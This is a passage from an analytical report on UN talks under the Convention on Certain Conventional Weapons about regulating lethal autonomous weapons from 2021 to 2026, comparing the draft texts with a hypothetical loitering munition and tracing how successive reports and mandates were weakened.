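Russia wanted the group to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems and exclude existing, highly autonomous weapons, which could leave the group with hardly any actual weapons to discuss. Russia thought further progress would be difficult without a common understanding of the term, but the paper gives only criteria for a definition without offering one. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Russia still noted that no agreed definition existed.

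Russia accepted that humans must keep control of autonomous weapons. It wanted each state to choose the form of that control, and argued that forms other than direct operation could also be effective. It rejected the concept of "meaningful human control", arguing that it was generally irrelevant to law and risked politicising the debate. The official who gave a weapon its task and ordered its use would be responsible for that use, and should have the knowledge to do so properly.

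The paper is more accommodating on practical limits. Russia acknowledged that restricting a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area could make it more predictable and so help it comply with IHL. The other groups proposed largely the same limits. Russia considered a special mandatory procedure for legal reviews unnecessary and urged more states to accept Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that already requires reviews of new weapons. That was a fair challenge to some of the countries offering advice on reviews, such as the United States, which has never ratified the treaty.

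Chile and Mexico disputed the claim that existing law was enough, repeating their 2021 argument that its rules assume a human makes a judgement at the moment force is used. They also thought IHL would need to cover a weapon's whole life, not only its use.

Landmines are a partial counterexample, because a mine explodes without anyone making a judgement at that moment. But governments did not rely on the general rules alone for mines, which have their own CCW protocol. Chile and Mexico also find in their own paper that IHL implicitly requires meaningful human control, so Russia could ask them the harder question of why states need a treaty to create a duty that already exists. The best answer is that governments can too easily dispute an implied rule, as Israel did with this one in 2023, and a treaty would at least settle the point among its parties.

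Russia's two later papers followed from the position it took in 2021. In July 2022 it submitted *Application of International Law to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the kind of legal analysis it had recommended in place of negotiations. Anand and Puscas include this paper in their comparison of the year's proposals. Russia's 2023 paper was about its armed forces' concept for weapons that use artificial intelligence. The armed forces had adopted the concept in 2022, according to a later Russian submission. Presenting a national concept is consistent with the view that each state should decide how to exercise control. Other governments may learn something about Russian policy from it, but it gives them no common standard for judging that policy.

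### One weapon under each text

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. In a hypothetical case, an army sends one to search 200 square kilometres of open desert for enemy radar vehicles for two hours. The operator sets the area, the time and the type of target but does not choose the individual vehicle. The warhead can kill the vehicle's crew. The operator can watch the munition over a radio link and call off an attack.

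The table shows how this munition would be treated under the 2022 *Principles and Good Practices*, the 2023 draft articles, both versions of Protocol VI and Russia's 2021 position. The entry for the revised protocol is based on its sponsors' description.

| Text | Covered? | Allowed? | Main conditions | No clear answer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led principles, 2022 | Yes: nobody identified a specific target before activation | Yes | Comply with IHL; anticipate and control effects as circumstances require | How large an area or how long a search is acceptable |
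| US-led draft articles, 2023 | Yes: it can select and attack with lethal force | Yes | Aim at "potential" military targets; adequate reliability; no excessive civilian harm expected | How reliable is reliable enough |
| Protocol VI, July 2022 | Yes | Probably | Meaningful human control; legal review; registration | Whether choosing an area and a target type is enough human judgement |
| Protocol VI, May 2023 | Yes | Probably | As above, plus predictable effects, rigorous testing and limits on use | How predictable the effects must be |
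| Russia, 2021 | Unclear | Yes | Comply with existing IHL; a responsible official assigns the task | Whether this weapon is "fully autonomous" |

Without the radio link, the two US-led texts would still allow the attack. The commander would lose a possible precaution and would have to be confident at launch about the whole two hours. Russia's position might not change either, since setting the task and the area could count as sufficient control.

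The link matters much more under Protocol VI, because an operator who cannot abort the attack does not have meaningful human control as the July draft defines it. If the ban in Article 3 applies only when both of its conditions are met, it would still not cover a lawful strike in an empty desert, but the state would break its separate duty to retain human control. The state might argue that a two-hour timer counts as "controlled deactivation", but the definition requires that operators themselves be able to stop the weapon. The 2023 revision, as its sponsors describe it, would prohibit the munition for the lack of control alone.

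The roadmap would have ruled out the weapon even with the link, because the roadmap's sponsors considered such a weapon outside meaningful human control by definition. The July draft also lists weapons "incapable of distinguishing" civilians from combatants as unlawful. This example is awkward because a sensor that recognises only radar vehicles cannot tell one person from another. The sponsors presumably meant that a weapon must be able to limit its attacks to lawful targets, which this one might do very well in the desert.

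Now suppose the search area includes a town with a civilian airport, and the munition cannot distinguish a mobile air-traffic radar from a military one. Launching it there would probably break the rule of distinction, with or without a radio link. The attack would be unacceptable under all the texts and to Russia, because they all accept that rule.

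## Why did the agreed reports say so little, and what happened to the texts?

The expert group's 2022 and 2023 reports added little to the accepted point that autonomous weapons must comply with existing law. The working draft of December 2025 restored some of the missing material. But when the CCW's review conference ended in November 2026, governments had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

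### 2022: five options and no choice

Russia blocked formal work at the March 2022 session, which opened less than two weeks after its invasion of Ukraine, so delegations first discussed the new proposals informally. The official report (Group of Governmental Experts, 2022) does not name Russia and records only that the meetings of 9 to 11 March were informal. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, arranged six more days of informal meetings in April and June. The group did not adopt an agenda until 25 July, and then had two days of formal debate on the year's ten working papers before turning to its report.

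A first draft of that report was ready on 25 July, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The revision of 28 July covered only the two opening sections, which in the final version deal with the mandate and procedure. A revision of the whole text followed on 29 July, and delegations adopted it that day with further oral changes. They probably settled the conclusions in the last hours.

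Those conclusions fill four paragraphs. States had told the group to "elaborate" possible measures, but paragraph 16 records that it "discussed the elaboration" of them, in effect an admission by the group that it had produced none.

Paragraph 17 lists the options delegations had presented: legally binding instruments, a non-binding instrument, clarification of existing obligations, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, and no further legal measures. Each option matches at least one of the year's papers, from Draft Protocol VI to Russia's. The list gives the options equal standing, although by then most participating states favoured the two-tier approach.

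Paragraph 18 repeats that the right to choose weapons is not unlimited. Paragraph 19 affirms that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act, including acts that may involve autonomous weapons. This is the only sentence with an obvious link to a rival text, as it is close to paragraph 24(a) of the US-led principles. The sponsors gained little from it, because the same rule opens the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

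The group recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals, and in November 2022 the CCW's member states gave it ten more days to meet in 2023.

### 2023: what the chair's draft lost

Lost time may explain part of the 2022 result, but it explains less of the 2023 result, because the group adopted its agenda on the first day of the March 2023 session. Damico's draft report, which the group had from 6 May, contained 15 paragraphs of conclusions (Group of Governmental Experts, 2023), while the report that delegations adopted on 19 May has eight (Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux, 2023).

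| Subject | Chair's draft, 6 May | Adopted report, 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Systems that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention | No definition; any description should allow for future technology |
| Ban on use | If effects in attacks cannot be "anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires in the circumstances | If the weapon cannot be used in compliance with IHL |
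| Limits on targets, time and area | Development and deployment "must include" them, where appropriate | States should set them, when necessary |
| Human control | Users must be able to interrupt or disable the system, where feasible and as IHL requires | Control is necessary for compliance with the law |
| Predictability | Measures to make systems sufficiently predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable | Nothing |
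| Accountability | Five measures, including investigation of incidents | Only training and instructions for operators |
| Risk and bias | Three paragraphs, including ethics reviews and automation bias | Nothing |
| Legal review | Must seek to assess lawfulness; should consider performance, tasks and targets | Restates the existing duty; encourages voluntary sharing of practice |
| Future work | Develop "a single set of measures" | The November meeting should decide |

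The change to the ban on use matters most for weapons that can be used lawfully in some places but not others, such as the munition that searches for radar vehicles. The draft would have specifically prohibited launching it over a town with a civilian airport if its user could not foresee what it would hit. The adopted sentence most naturally applies to weapons that nobody could use lawfully anywhere, so it would not cover this munition. Attacking the town this way would still violate IHL, but the group's report would not help a commander understand why.

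Damico had adapted the deleted wording from the US-led principles of 2022, not from the proposals of states that wanted a treaty. He had turned a design requirement in those principles into a condition of use.

Changing "must" to "should" weakened the text less than it might seem, because the draft had required only "possible measures, where appropriate", which already left each government a good deal of discretion. Still, under the draft, a government that set no limits on a weapon's duration or area would have had to explain why none was appropriate, whereas the adopted text lets it treat the limits as advice.

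Supporters of human control did gain one sentence in the adopted report, a general statement that control is necessary, which the draft had lacked. But the sentence does not specify who must exercise control or when, and it omits the power to interrupt an attack. Russia had accepted in 2021 that humans must keep some form of control, so it probably gave up little by agreeing to it.

The "single set of measures" would have required the group to merge the rival proposals into one text. Damico had also planned to annex a summary of the discussions under his own responsibility, but the adopted report's only annex is a list of documents.

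### How much was Russia's doing?

Russia insisted on 19 May that observers leave the room. Campaign groups and academics therefore missed part of the final bargaining, and it is hard to tell from public evidence which government asked for each deletion.

Russia clearly caused much of the procedural disruption in both years. Its share of the blame for the reports' thin content is less certain, because the US-led group and Israel also had reasons to want the cuts. The State Department had doubts about treaty negotiations, so a change in Russia's position would probably not have produced a mandate for them.

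Because the group worked by consensus, these objections led to deletions instead of recorded dissents. If the group had voted, the majority could have adopted a two-tier text in 2022 over Russia's opposition. But the consensus rule did not create the disagreement, and the states most reluctant to accept limits could have stayed outside any treaty the majority wrote.

Campaigners charged that the sceptics' reasoning was circular, and the 2023 ban on use is a good example, since it amounts to forbidding the unlawful use of weapons. The ICRC was more positive and thought that a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits had emerged. That is a fair description of the paragraph on limits, because IHL does not itself mention a weapon's operating time or the size of its search area. The group used these limits again in its next round of drafting.

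### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023, the CCW's member states told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a report to CCW members (2025). Delegations had disagreed over the word "instrument" in 2021. This time the states added "without prejudging its nature" to the mandate, so the elements could go into a protocol or a voluntary code.

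The Dutch government explains in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The group had to report to the review conference at the end of 2026. It was to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, but it did not.

Meanwhile, procedural disputes disrupted the CCW's annual meetings. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless other states restricted observers, so delegations met informally throughout (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. By then, according to Reaching Critical Will, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the group's working draft.

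That working draft, known as the rolling text, was provisional. The December 2025 version, by the GGE on LAWS, opens with the caveat that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. Several of its clauses have a recognisable history:

- **Effects.** Paragraph III.2 prohibits use if a weapon's effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. This is Damico's deleted clause with "limited" in place of "controlled". The new word is easier to satisfy before launch, for instance with a timer or a boundary.
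- **Limits on use.** Paragraph III.7.B advises states to restrict targets, duration and area, as the 2023 report did. It adds the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake on its own.
- **Possession and transfer.** Paragraph III.4 bars states from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Draft Protocol VI had a similar list of forbidden activities. The rolling text lets states keep the minimum number they need for training and for developing countermeasures.
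- **Legal review.** Paragraph IV.1 repeats the 2023 report almost entirely, including its exceptions for national security and commercial secrets when states share their practices.

Unlike Draft Protocol VI of July 2022, the rolling text would also accept a self-destruct mechanism in place of an operator's ability to deactivate the weapon. Paragraph III.7.D recommends that operators be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon contain a self-destruct or similar mechanism. A munition without a radio link would satisfy this if it destroyed itself after two hours.

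Reaching Critical Will reports that in January 2026 some participants still wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability to the text. Damico's draft of May 2023 had included all three.

### The cuts of September 2026

According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement the next day. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

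Three weeks later, the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Post's investigation drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to a fuller summary by the Xinhua reporter 谭, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). American and Russian diplomats also removed requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics. They did so on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and civil society absent. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

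If this account is right, the US position had shifted since 2023, when the US-led draft articles called for "adequate reliability". The US was also revising its military directive on autonomous weapons in September 2026. According to the Post, the existing 2023 directive contained several provisions similar to those the diplomats had removed.

Like the two powers, Türkiye was sceptical. According to a UN transcript, it stated for the record that the final report's references to control and human judgement created no standard beyond existing IHL, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

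### The review conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the Seventh Review Conference to open treaty negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their deadline for a binding protocol was 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was a large majority of the CCW's 128 members, but the conference worked by consensus.

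*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the seven-state proposal were in square brackets, which usually mean that delegations have not agreed on the wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

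On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed to understand. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal and that Russia was among the states stalling.

The treaty supporters made further concessions overnight. At about two on Saturday morning, they were prepared to accept the wording "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 both were gone from the text, and the group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

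Responsibility for this outcome is easier to assign than in 2023. Løvold names Russia as the state that refused the word "negotiate", and the Russian head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed a specific mandate for a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Russia's objections to particular words are better documented than American ones, but no report suggests that the United States would have accepted a treaty mandate if Russia had agreed to one.

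Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to start drafting. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

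The Swiss description is accurate but incomplete. The 2021 mandate was for "possible measures" and the 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument, while the new one is for the instrument itself. That instrument may contain binding or optional rules, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains. The expert group has until 2028 to write it and recommend whether it should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Russia, the United States or any other member can block that recommendation too.
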